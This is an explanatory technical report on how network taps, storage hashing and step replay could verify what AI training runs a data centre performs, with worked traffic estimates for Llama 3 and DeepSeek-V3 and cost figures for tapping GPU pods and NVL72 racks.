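# Monitoring model-parallel training traffic within and across AI chip clusters

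## How training traffic is divided among racks, pods and sites

Large AI models train on thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs. No single chip has enough memory for such a model, so engineers split the model and its training data across many chips, which then exchange numbers constantly for weeks or months. One proposed inspection method is to record this traffic, which may allow an outsider to tell whether a data centre is training a model and whether its operator has described the work truthfully. How much the outsider can learn depends heavily on where the recording happens, because some traffic stays within a single server and some crosses the whole building or runs to another one.

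### Why anyone would watch

Interest in monitoring this traffic comes from proposals for international agreements on AI. A state might agree to test its strongest models before wide release, or to stop developing a model with unmanageable risks, but probably only if it could check that its rivals were following the same rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes this check using two roles from computer security. The prover, a company or government, makes claims about its own computing, and the verifier tests those claims, knowing that the prover may be lying.

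Baker and colleagues consider only computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They give the verifier four jobs: confirming that declared models and outputs came from the declared computation, confirming that the results of any tests on them are genuine, accounting for all the computing in known data centres, and making sure that there are no hidden data centres. A prover trying to cheat would target whichever job the verifier does worst. Traffic records can help to match computation to declarations and to account for known data centres, but they can't help to find hidden ones.

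Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a link for inspection, are one of six "layers" of evidence in Baker and colleagues' framework. The others are security features inside the chips, sensors for quantities such as power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but they expect a determined state to evade the technical layers until research has advanced considerably. One open problem they list for taps is how to use a record of everything a cluster's chips sent one another to show that the cluster ran the declared workload and nothing else.

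Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that rules on data-centre computation can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe needs narrow-purpose verification hardware inside the data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have vetted and can use to examine evidence without exposing secrets. The two reports share an author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement counts for a little less.

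### Four ways to split a model, and what each one sends

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model reads a batch of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and predicts what comes next. The backward pass then computes the gradients, one number for each model parameter, which show how to adjust the parameters to improve the predictions. Each layer of the model passes a list of numbers called activations to the next layer for every token. The length of that list is the model's width, written *h* below.

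Data parallelism runs several copies of the model on different text. The copies would diverge if each applied only its own gradients, so once per step they combine them with an all-reduce, an operation in which chips sum their numbers and each receives the total. A model with *P* 16-bit (two-byte) parameters has 2*P* bytes of gradients per step. With *d* copies, the common ring all-reduce requires each copy to send 2(*d* − 1)/*d* times that amount, which is nearly double when *d* is large. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that the forward pass needs no exchange between copies and that the gradient exchange can run in the background while the chips keep computing. A popular variant, fully sharded data parallelism, also splits the stored parameters among the copies and gathers them layer by layer, which adds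 some traffic to the forward pass.

The remaining methods are forms of model parallelism: they split one copy of the model over several chips.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Part of each layer multiplies its input by one large matrix and then by another. Each of *t* chips holds some columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second, so it can do both multiplications without communicating. Each chip's result is only a partial sum, and the chips must add their partial sums together before the next computation can start. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the standard count as two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each over *h* numbers per token. Every chip therefore sends 8*h*(*t* − 1)/*t* numbers per token for each layer. Unlike the gradient exchange,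 these all-reduces hold up the computation while they run.

Pipeline parallelism assigns successive groups of layers to successive groups of chips. At each boundary between groups, the chips send only *h* numbers per token forward and another *h* per token back as gradients. This is by far the least traffic per token of any of the splits.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a set of separate sub-networks ("experts") and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Engineers place the experts on different chips, and each token is sent to the chips that hold its chosen experts. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the amount each chip sends at about *T* · *K* · *h* · (*E* − 1)/*E* numbers per layer, where *T* is the number of tokens on the chip, *K* the number of experts each token visits,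 *h* the number of values that represent each token, and *E* the number of chips that share the experts. Returning the results doubles this amount, and the backward pass repeats both transfers. The volume grows with the number of experts each token visits but does not change when more experts are added to the model.

### A dense model with 405 billion parameters

Meta's Llama 3 405B is a good worked example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes both the model and the network it was trained on in detail. The model is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token, so training it creates no expert traffic. It has 126 layers and a width of 16,384.

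At a pipeline boundary each token carries 16,384 numbers of two bytes, about 32 KB, in each direction. Tensor parallelism reduces the same 32 KB four times in each of 126 layers, which comes to about 16.5 MB per token. The gradients come to 405 billion times two bytes, or 810 GB per step. (Meta in fact summed its gradients in 32-bit numbers, which makes 1,620 GB.)

The 810 GB flow is not the largest per chip. In one stage of the run, Meta used 16,384 GPUs, with 8-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128 copies of the model. Each copy occupied 128 GPUs and processed 131,072 tokens per step. With these settings and 16-bit numbers throughout, the formulas give the following results.

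| Kind of parallelism | What moves | Size | Sent by one GPU per step | Usual reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial sums, four all-reduces per layer | 16.5 MB per token | about 237 GB | One server or rack |
| Pipeline | Activations forward, gradients back | 32 KB per token each way | up to 4.3 GB each way | Between racks |
| Data | Gradients | 810 GB per step | about 13 GB | Between pods |
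| Expert | Tokens on their way to experts and back | None in a dense model | None | One rack, or several servers |

The pipeline figure is rough. The 2021 Megatron-LM paper describes a way to divide the boundary traffic among the eight GPUs of a server, which cuts it to an eighth. The interleaved schedule that Meta used gives each GPU several separate groups of layers, which multiplies the number of boundaries. Neither technique changes the order of the list much.

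The last column follows from these amounts. At the speed Meta reported, a step takes roughly six seconds. Each GPU had a network connection of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s. Sending the 237 GB of tensor traffic over it would take nearly five seconds, and the computation would be stalled for most of that time. Tensor traffic therefore stays on NVLink, NVIDIA's much faster short-range connection, which joined the eight GPUs in each server. The gradients need only about a quarter of a second on the network connection, and they can travel while the chips do other work.

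In Meta's cluster, each rack held two servers with 16 GPUs in total, 192 racks made a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods made up the cluster. All the GPUs in a pod could send at full speed at the same time. The network between pods had only a seventh of that capacity, so Meta tuned its parallelism and job scheduler to keep traffic off those links. One copy of the model filled eight racks, so 24 copies would fit exactly into a pod. The whole run needed at least six pods. If the scheduler kept each copy inside one pod, the only training traffic that had to pass between pods was the gradients and the parameters that go with them.

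### A more recent run

Many large models since Llama 3 (2024) are mixtures of experts. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes training one on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs, and its traffic pattern was quite different from Llama 3's. DeepSeek used pipeline and expert parallelism but no tensor parallelism, which was too inefficient on the H800. The H800 is a version of NVIDIA's H100 with slower NVLink to comply with regulations.

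DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, which DeepSeek spread over eight servers, with four experts on each GPU. Each token goes to eight experts, and the model restricts these to at most four servers. Without that limit, a token might have to cross the network to all eight. A token crosses the InfiniBand network once per server, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs inside. Tokens are sent out in 8-bit numbers and results come back in 16-bit numbers. With a model width of about 7,000, the NVIDIA formula gives roughly 165 KB per token for each layer in the forward pass. The four-server limit cuts worst-case traffic between servers by at least half.

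Slow links inside the server pushed DeepSeek towards a design that sends much of the model-parallel traffic over the slower network outside it, which happens to help inspectors because taps are easier to fit there. Faster hardware has the opposite effect. NVIDIA's engineers tuned the same model on two systems, each time spreading the experts over 64 GPUs. On H100s, the data exchange among those GPUs spans eight servers and would take up nearly half of each training step with standard software. On the newer GB200 system, which connects 72 GPUs by NVLink in a single rack, the whole exchange stays inside the rack.

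Whichever company makes the chips, training setups generally seem to put heavy traffic on the shortest links and split the model into pipeline stages across the longer ones. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* recommends this explicitly. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) reports the same arrangement on a supercomputer with 12 GPU units per node. Its largest models, with 100 and 220 billion parameters, had their experts divided among the 12 units of one node and their pipelines spread across four or eight nodes.

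### The networks an inspector meets

A data centre for AI contains several networks, and the same GPU may sit on four of them.

The scale-up network has the fastest links, which are NVLink in the examples above. It joins accelerators into a scale-up domain, such as the eight GPUs in an H100 server or the 72 in a GB200 rack. The scale-out network connects these domains within the building, usually over InfiniBand or Ethernet. In DeepSeek's cluster, it gave each GPU about a quarter of the NVLink bandwidth. A scale-out network can also consist of several parallel networks. DeepSeek built eight, called "planes", and connected one GPU from each server to each plane, so an inspector who tapped a single plane would have direct access to one GPU in eight.

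A storage network carries training data from the file system to the servers and checkpoints, the saved states of a partly trained model, back to the file system. Checkpoint writes come in bursts. Meta's storage for Llama 3 sustained 2 TB/s and peaked at 7 TB/s, and checkpointing could saturate it for short periods. A management network carries job schedules, training scripts and administrators' logins. It moves little data, but that data describes the work most directly. An uplink to the outside world carries users' requests and the model's answers. Engineers call traffic between the machines in a data centre east-west, and traffic between the data centre and the outside north-south. Operators with several sites also have links between them, which *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures* (Shah, 2026), a presentation from the chipmaker Broadcom, calls scale-across.

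Some operators run storage and management traffic through shared switches instead of physically separate networks, so the inspector has to sort the traffic afterwards.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by the Substack author nacicankaya, explains that a tap captures traffic on its own level and traffic on its way to higher levels, but misses traffic that stays below. If an inspector had tapped every link from the racks up to the pod network in Meta's cluster, the records would contain the gradient exchange, because the GPUs that held the same slice of the model in different copies sat in different racks. They would also contain the traffic across about half of the pipeline boundaries, if neighbouring stages sat in neighbouring servers, because each rack held two servers and traffic between those two never left the rack. They would contain no tensor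 traffic. Taps on the links between pods would miss the pipeline traffic as well, and would capture only the gradient traffic that passed from one pod to another.

### Three things a tap can record

The least intrusive way to monitor traffic is to record how many bytes went from where to where, and when. Training traffic has a strong rhythm. In DeepSeek's run, each step took 19.9 seconds, and the copies of the model had to combine their gradients once per step. The rhythm can change during a run, however. Meta began with 4 million tokens per batch and went to 8 and then 16 million. For the last stretch, on very long texts, it cut the number of copies from 128 to 8 and instead split each text among 16 GPUs, a method called context parallelism. This was an ordinary run, yet its traffic pattern at the end differed from that of the first week, so an inspector would need the declared schedule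 to interpret the counts.

A second kind of record is a fingerprint, or hash, a short string computed from the data that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. In nacicankaya's design, the tap timestamps the traffic and signs and logs only the packet headers and the hashes of the contents, while the prover keeps the contents. Later the verifier can pick a hash and demand the data behind it, which both sides then examine on hardware they have each vetted. The verifier never has to hold the prover's model, and the prover can't quietly substitute other data. This works well for anything the prover has room to store, such as users' requests. Traffic between accelerators is far too large to store in full, and recomputing it tends to give numbers that differ in the last digits, which is enough to fail a hash check. This is a serious obstacle to replay, which means rerunning a declared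 computation to see whether it reproduces the recorded traffic.

The third possibility is to record the content itself: the activations, gradients and tokens. Content is the best evidence of what a cluster was computing, since the numbers inside a particular computation are close to unique to it, and an inspector can compare them approximately where a hash would simply fail. It is also exactly what the prover most wants to protect. At these volumes only samples look practical, so nacicankaya suggests that taps between accelerators might store the sampled numbers themselves. (Some proposals skip recording and set interconnect limits instead, which cap how much data a group of accelerators may exchange with the rest of the world.)

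### Why model-parallel traffic does not prove training

A model too large to train on one chip is often too large to run on one, so developers split models in the same ways for inference, the use of a finished model. Zhao and colleagues avoid tensor parallelism in training but use it selectively in inference to shorten the wait for each token, and they describe expert parallelism as essential to serving the model quickly. According to figures collected by nacicankaya, DeepSeek processed users' prompts on groups of 4 servers and generated answers on groups of 18.

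Newer systems also keep expert traffic inside one NVLink domain. *LatentMoE* (2026), a paper on the design of mixture-of-experts models, assumes a deployment with the experts spread over 64 GPUs in one domain, the same arrangement that NVIDIA's engineers chose for training. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) measures the expert exchange for two current models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, on eight GPUs and on a 72-GPU rack, with 1 to 4,096 tokens per GPU. Zhao and colleagues also used 4,096 tokens per GPU when they tested the exchange as it occurs in training, so message size alone will not reliably distinguish training from inference.

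Inference has no backward pass, so activations cross a pipeline boundary in one direction, no gradients come back, and separate copies of the model do not need to synchronise. A large, regular exchange between copies is therefore much better evidence of training than any amount of tensor or expert traffic. However, in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, the model first has to generate huge numbers of attempts, which is inference. A data centre could therefore look as if it were serving customers for much of a training run, even if nobody were trying to disguise it.

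Copies of the model can also exchange data less often. In low-communication training, of which DiLoCo is the best-known method, separate groups of chips each train a copy alone for many steps, then exchange the accumulated changes to the parameters. Each exchange is about as large as one step's gradients, so exchanging once every hundred steps cuts the average traffic between groups about a hundredfold. Tensor, pipeline and expert traffic within each group stays the same. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across distant sites will eventually lose little efficiency, and they conclude that verification would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

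## Tapping the links of a 256-GPU pod

In the April 2026 research note on network taps, Naci Cankaya (nacicankaya), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculates what it would cost to tap a pod that the manufacturer Supermicro sells as a unit. The pod has 32 servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs each. xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre from this hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $9.3 billion for 200,000 GPUs, including land and utilities, or about $12 million per pod. One copy of Llama 3 405B occupied 128 GPUs, so a pod has room for two.

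### What a tap sees at each level

The GPUs inside each server exchange data over NVLink. In this pod NVLink uses copper, which needs a much more complicated tap than fibre. Everything that leaves a server goes to a leaf switch, in the first of two layers of switches. The second layer, the spine switches, connects the leaf switches to one another and the pod to other pods.

Taps between the servers and the leaf switches would capture everything that one server sends another. With the Llama 3 layout, where each pipeline stage fills one server, that includes the gradients and the traffic at every pipeline boundary. With DeepSeek's layout, it includes the tokens sent to experts in other servers. If the pod is serving users, it can also include key-value caches, the intermediate results that a model stores to avoid reprocessing the text for every new word. DeepSeek's service handles prompts and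 answers on separate groups of servers, so it has to move these caches from one group to the other.

Taps between leaf and spine switches capture traffic between servers unless both servers are on the same leaf switch. nacicankaya expects this to be the lowest practical level for taps in most data centres. Going lower takes more taps, often on links with very little light to spare.

Taps on the links between pods would capture mostly gradients, but these would still help distinguish training from serving. A training run larger than one pod has to combine gradients across these links. A pod that only serves users has little need to send activations to other pods, since DeepSeek's serving groups of 4 and 18 servers both fit inside a pod of 32. The taps would miss a training run that fits inside one pod, but such a run would be small or very slow. The 2,048-GPU run behind DeepSeek-V3 would have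 taken at least eight times as long on 256 GPUs.

Taps on the storage network would show which datasets the servers read, which model weights they load and which checkpoints they save.

### Splitting the light

A simple optical splitter consists of two glass fibres with their cores fused, so that some of the light in one leaks into the other. The splitter contains no electronics and adds no delay. It also gives the verifier no way to alter the data, which matters to a prover worried about sabotage of a training run. A 90/10 splitter leaves 90% of the light on the live link and sends 10% to the recorder.

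Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB). If a fraction *f* of the light continues, the loss is −10 log₁₀ *f*, so each halving adds 3 dB of loss, the figure that FOA's *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices* gives for splitters in general. Losses along a link add up. Engineers measure optical power in dBm, the number of decibels above or below one milliwatt. A typical 400-gigabit single-mode transmitter sends 0 to +3 dBm, or one to two milliwatts, on each of its parallel channels.

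| Splitter | Loss on the live link | Loss on the copy | Strength of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.46 dB | 10 dB | −10 to −7 dBm |
| 95/5 | 0.22 dB | 13 dB | −13 to −10 dBm |

Joining the splitter to the fibre costs another 0.1 dB, and imperfections in the glass up to 0.2 dB.

A link still works after this if its total loss stays within its loss budget, the most the standard allows between transmitter and receiver. Single-mode fibre has a core about 9 micrometres wide, which leaves the light only one path. The standard for a common 400-gigabit single-mode link allows at least 2.7 dB. Four connectors use 1.4 dB and 100 metres of fibre uses 0.04 dB, which leaves about 1.26 dB. A 90/10 splitter uses up to 0.76 dB of that, leaving a margin of at least 0.5 dB. Running the cable directly, without patch panels, removes two connectors and adds 0.7 dB to the margin.

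Multimode fibre has a core of about 50 micrometres, and light takes many paths through it, which blurs the signal over distance. Operators use it on short links because its lasers are cheap. According to nacicankaya, multimode links inside the pod could tolerate only a 95/5 splitter, and only with direct cabling. The 5% of light split off for the copy would need amplifying, but no suitable optical amplifier exists for the 850-nanometre light these links use, so nacicankaya does not expect passive taps to work on them at all.

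The copy is weak even on single-mode fibre. The best simple detector that nacicankaya found for today's links needs −9.7 dBm. With a 90/10 splitter, the copy ranges from 0.3 dB below that level to 2.7 dB above it, depending on the transmitter. Avalanche photodiodes, more sensitive detectors already in volume production, work down to about −12.1 dBm and give a comfortable margin. The next generation of links signals about twice as fast, and the best simple detector for it needs −4.8 dBm. At that speed, the recorder will need amplification or something equivalent with either splitter.

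These calculations assume healthy links, but real fleets contain many unhealthy ones. nacicankaya cites *Production Monitoring of Optics in Meta Datacenters*, in which John, He and colleagues report the lowest power that each optical module of one type received over a day. The first percentile was −3.42 dBm, and the lowest readings were below −8 dBm. A splitter weakens every link by the same amount, so links already near the limit start to fail. nacicankaya expects a 0.5 dB loss to raise the failure rate measurably. That favours 95/5 splitters, which halve the loss on the live link but also halve the strength of the copy.

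A few extra failures matter a lot in training, because thousands of GPUs have to finish each step together. John and colleagues warn that a single broken link can delay a whole job. Brief interruptions also disrupt training. Drew Alduino, an engineer at Meta, called link interruptions a more relevant measure than component failures at an industry meeting covered by Converge Digest. It is not yet known whether splitters would cause many interruptions. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* lists passive splitting at current link speeds under realistic conditions as an open question, which the engineering firm Amodo is investigating.

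### One link in 256

nacicankaya assumes that the pod has 256 links to other pods, each running at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) in each direction. Together they can carry 204.8 terabits per second (Tb/s). A recorder that kept all of it at full load would fill 2.2 million terabytes of storage a day. Permanent taps on a handful of links would be affordable, but the prover would know which links the verifier could not see.

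The proposal is to put a splitter on every link and record only a small part of the traffic at a time. Each splitter sends a copy of the light to a selector, an optical switch that passes the light from one randomly chosen link to a recorder and blocks the rest. The prover cannot predict which link is selected. The selector switches the light directly, so sampling doesn't require decoding all 204.8 Tb/s.

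The selector would cost $10,000 to $15,000, judging by the retail price of about $5,000 for a 64-port model. The recorder needs one FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture), which costs about $5,000. Amplification and other parts bring the upper estimate to about $25,000 per pod, or 0.2% of the pod's cost. This estimate covers only parts, not the physical security that keeps anyone from running a cable around the taps.

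It also assumes that the links already use single-mode fibre. If they don't, someone has to replace the transceivers at both ends of all 256 links. At nacicankaya's price for the same job on storage links, that would add about $150,000 and bring the total to roughly 1.5% of the pod's cost. Many 400-gigabit links also spread their data over several parallel fibres, which nacicankaya lists as an unresolved problem for optical taps.

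nacicankaya puts the sample at 0.01% of the traffic, or about 20 Gb/s. At first sight this does not fit the design, since one open link out of 256 is 0.39% of the traffic. At full load that link carries 800 Gb/s, counting both directions. The figures agree if the recorder keeps about one part in 39 of what the open link carries, for example by recording for 26 milliseconds of every second. The rate is a choice, limited mainly by the cost of optical parts and of storing the evidence.

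Even this small sample contains a lot of data. Suppose a training job moves 1 TB over the pod's links in each step. A real run would be in this range, since with a ring all-reduce the Llama 3 run would have sent about 1.6 TB of gradients out of each such pod per step. At 1 TB per step, the sample contains 100 MB on average, or 50 million gradient values at two bytes each. At six seconds a step, that adds up to 1.4 TB a day, which fits on an ordinary disk.

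These figures are averages. A gradient exchange may last only a fraction of a second, so the recorder may be idle and miss it. This hardly matters over a day's 14,400 steps. Even low-communication training, with one exchange every hundred steps, would leave about 14 GB a day.

So the verifier can expect to find traces of any large training run that spans several pods. It is harder to tell whether a given trace came from the work the prover declared.

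### Matching a trace to declared work

A verifier can't interpret fifty million gradient values without knowing which job, layer and step they belong to. nacicankaya proposes that the prover label every transfer with the job, type of data, layer, token position and training step. The labels are tiny compared with the data. They prove nothing by themselves, since the prover writes them, but with them the verifier doesn't have to search for the sample among all the intermediate results of a training step.

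Labels and samples are useful only if the verifier can read the traffic. NVIDIA is moving towards encryption throughout its systems, including NVLink. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's accelerators do not encrypt their internal links. An operator that encrypts its links can usually keep the keys and supply them later. But if the hardware is designed to hide the keys even from the operator, the prover would have to leave the tapped links unencrypted, or the two sides would need a more complicated active tap.

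In the next stage, replay, the prover hands over the checkpoint, code and training data for the labelled step inside a facility that both sides have secured. A machine there recomputes the step, and the verifier compares the result with the sample. One step of the Llama 3 run took 16,384 GPUs about six seconds, or 27 GPU-hours. The verifier may need to repeat most of that computation to check a single sample, because the values crossing a link in an all-reduce are often partial sums over many copies of the model. If the prover saves a checkpoint every hundred steps, the verifier must also replay about fifty steps on average to reach the right one. Each check then takes around 1,400 GPU-hours.

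Random checks keep the total computing manageable. According to *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), if an auditor replays *s* randomly chosen steps from a run of *N* steps, *k* of them false, the chance of catching at least one false step is 1 − C(*N*−*k*, *s*)/C(*N*, *s*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Ten checks on a 200-step run with five false steps succeed only 23% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to sampled traffic. If 1% of the samples come from undeclared work, 300 random checks will hit at least one with 95% probability. At 1,400 GPU-hours each, those checks would take about as much computing as the Llama 3 cluster did in a day, which seems reasonable for a run that lasts months.

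All of this assumes that an honest replay gives the same result as the original, but on GPUs it usually doesn't. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and how it splits them depends on the hardware, the software and the task size.

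Most recent work on this problem concerns inference. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation in language models' answers to batch size, the number of requests a GPU processes together. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that the company wrote versions of the main operations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The small open model Qwen3-8B then produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* puts the resulting loss of throughput at about 61.5%, but Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, puts it at about 20% and adds that DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for similar software in its V4 models.

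Other projects try to make results reproducible with less slowdown or across different GPUs. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text at normal speed, rechecks it with sums in a fixed order, and discards whatever fails the check. It does this extra work only for requests that need exact results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports software whose linear layers, the large matrix multiplications in a model, give identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

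Cankaya argues that provers need not change their software. Ordinary inference programs on rented GPUs gave identical bits whenever the experiment fixed the GPU model, the software, the number format, the tensor-parallel split and the batch size. The content of the other requests in a batch made no difference. True randomness appeared only in certain routines for compressed models, where parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts every bit of a GPU's result, and tested it on a full forward pass of a 4-billion-parameter model. A verifier with the right records would therefore not need the prover's hardware. Of those records, only the batch size changes while a model is running, and recording it takes one number per forward pass.

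There is less evidence for training, but it is quite encouraging. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s so that anyone can replay any step bit for bit on a single device. They fixed the order of the training data and of the sums within and between GPUs, including the all-reduce. Training cost about five times as much as with standard PyTorch. The fixed-order all-reduce took 1.13 times as long as the normal one on two servers and 3.54 times as long on six.

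A verifier might be able to reduce the fivefold overhead, because part of it comes from making results identical across NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors, and an inspector could replay the training on the same model of GPU. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Neither project came close to a run with thousands of GPUs, but Donaghy and colleagues used only data parallelism, which produces the kind of traffic that crosses between pods.

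This task may also not require bit-exact replay. If the recorder stored the sampled values, an approximate match is enough, because fifty million values won't agree to several digits by chance. Exactness matters more for another threat that Cankaya describes, in which a prover hides information in digits that the verifier cannot check.

Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed of H100 server racks, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results.

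### Storage taps

Stored files are easier to verify because a dataset or a set of weights sits on disk as fixed bits, so the prover can reproduce it exactly and the hash will match. nacicankaya therefore proposes hashing and timestamping all storage traffic, without sampling, while the prover keeps the files. The taps have to separate the contents from the packet headers added in transit, because operators rarely keep the headers and a hash that included them would be impossible to reproduce. Storing the headers would roughly triple the verifier's storage.

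The verifier could compare the hashes with those of declared models and datasets. This would reveal a server that loaded undeclared weights, but not extra, unreported use of a declared model, because the servers would load nothing new. Checkpoints also give the verifier fixed points from which to start a replay.

Storage traffic comes in bursts, which lowers the price of monitoring it. The pod's 128 storage ports could carry 25.6 Tb/s, but figures from DeepSeek's file system suggest that average use is about 6% of that. nacicankaya allows for 3 Tb/s per pod, provided that operators don't let all their pods saturate storage at once. The Llama 3 run would have stayed well within this allowance, since Meta's storage peaked at 7 TB/s, or less than 1 Tb/s per 256 GPUs.

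The chips for hashing would cost $15,000 to $30,000 per pod and the optical parts $20,000 to $30,000. Together they come to 0.3 to 0.5% of the pod's cost. If no part of the storage network uses single-mode fibre, new transceivers add about $40,000 and bring the total to 0.6 to 0.8%. So storage taps may cost more than random sampling of the links between pods, but they produce evidence that is far easier to check.

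### Parts for every data centre

A global agreement would need taps on many pods. nacicankaya cites Epoch AI's estimates that AI computing worldwide amounted to about 15 million H100-equivalents at the time of writing and would reach about 100 million by 2027. Those figures equal about 58,600 and 390,600 pods of this size. The note's totals fit the larger figure, although its text mentions the smaller one. The table gives totals for both, for taps on storage and on one level of the compute network.

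| Part | For 15 million H100-equivalents | For 100 million | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical selectors | 58,600 | 390,600 | About 10,000 optical circuit switches in 2023, with over 50,000 forecast by 2029 |
| Single-mode transceivers, if every pod needs new ones | 37.5 million | 250 million | About 71 million 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit units forecast for 2026 |
| Splitters | 19 million | 125 million | About 200 million for China Mobile alone over 2025–27 |
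| FPGAs | 0.2 to 0.4 million | 1.6 to 2.7 million | Probably low millions a year |

The larger column probably overstates the need, because newer accelerators do more computing per network link. In either case, optical switches and single-mode transceivers are obstacles because manufacturers already struggle to meet demand for them, but splitters are not. nacicankaya suggests starting with the links to the outside world, where *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves. Storage taps could follow within months or a year, and taps between accelerators over several years. Recent increases in sales forecasts for optical switches suggest manufacturers could expand production if governments placed orders.

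## The NVL72 rack: traffic that never leaves the copper

In a pod of eight-GPU servers, almost everything except tensor traffic travels between servers over optical fibre, where a splitter can copy it. NVIDIA's newer GB200 NVL72 uses NVLink to connect 72 GPUs in one rack with copper cables, and an inspector has no simple way to copy the traffic on those cables.

### Seventy-two GPUs and nine switch trays

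NVIDIA lists 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs for the rack. The GPUs have 13.4 TB of memory in total, and the CPUs add 17 TB of slower memory. Each GPU has 18 NVLink ports. NVIDIA lists 144 ports for each of the nine switch trays, enough for two from every GPU, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. At 100 GB/s per port, the rack can move 130 TB/s, counting both directions. That is about five times the capacity of all 256 links out of the Supermicro pod, which has more than three times as many GPUs.

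Copper provides this speed cheaply, but only over three to five metres. The latest version of the rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 5,000 copper cables totalling more than two miles, according to The Decoder's *With Groq 3 LPX, Nvidia adds dedicated inference hardware to its platform* (2026).

Meta spread each copy of Llama 3 405B over 128 GPUs in 16 servers, so taps between the servers could have captured the pipeline traffic. At 16 bytes of memory per parameter, a common figure for training, one copy needs about 6.5 TB and would fit in a single GB200 rack. The pipeline traffic would then stay on the rack's copper links, and taps between racks would miss it.

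| Traffic | Pod of eight-GPU servers | NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Stays in the server | Stays in the rack |
| Pipeline | Crosses between servers | Stays in the rack if one copy of the model fits |
| Expert | Crosses between servers | Stays in the rack if up to 72 GPUs share the experts |
| Key-value caches | Cross between servers | Stay in the rack if it handles both prompts and answers |
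| Gradients | Cross between servers and pods | Leave the rack if the run uses more than one |
| Storage and outside traffic | Leaves the server | Leaves the rack |

When a rack holds several copies of a smaller model, its GPUs can add up their gradients over NVLink first and send out only the sum. A tap outside the rack then captures less traffic per copy, though it can still be used to detect the rhythm of the training steps. nacicankaya expects the growth of copper racks to make taps on storage and links to the outside world more important.

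### Why a splitter does not work on copper

An optical splitter diverts a little light and leaves a signal that the receiver can still read, but fast copper links have too little signal margin for this. The newest send about 224 gigabits per second over each pair of wires, using four voltage levels to encode two bits at a time. The signal can lose up to 45 dB along the way, leaving about one part in 30,000 of its original power, and the receiver needs a dedicated signal processor to recover the data. A branch in the wire would weaken the signal further and reflect part of it back along the line. So a copper tap has to either decode the signal completely and retransmit it, or sit at a point where this already happens.

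Even NVIDIA may have little signal margin to spare. In September 2026, it lowered its published NVLink bandwidth for the Rubin rack from 260 to 216 TB/s without explanation (TechRadar, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, 2026). An analyst cited in Schilling's *Für Vera Rubin* (2026) claims that signal quality was the reason.

### Copying traffic in the switch or along the cable

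nacicankaya considers two kinds of copper tap. One is a modified switch, or "tapswitch". Inside a switch chip the data exists as ordinary bits, so a redesigned chip could copy a sample of them to a monitoring port. This would add no delay to the live traffic and need very little extra chip area. The obstacle is that nobody except NVIDIA can redesign NVIDIA's switch chips.

The advantage of a tapswitch is that all NVLink traffic between GPUs passes through the nine switch trays, so nine modified trays would cover a rack. Each tray connects to all 72 GPUs, so even one modified tray would give the verifier a view of every GPU, but the operator would know which tray was modified.

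The other option is a retimer, a repeater chip that sits on a cable, decodes the weakened signal and sends out a clean copy. Retimers for 224-gigabit links were due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026. A standard retimer doesn't expose the decoded bits, so its manufacturer would have to add an output for the verifier. This approach replaces dependence on NVIDIA with dependence on a retimer company, and it requires adding chips to thousands of cables in every rack.

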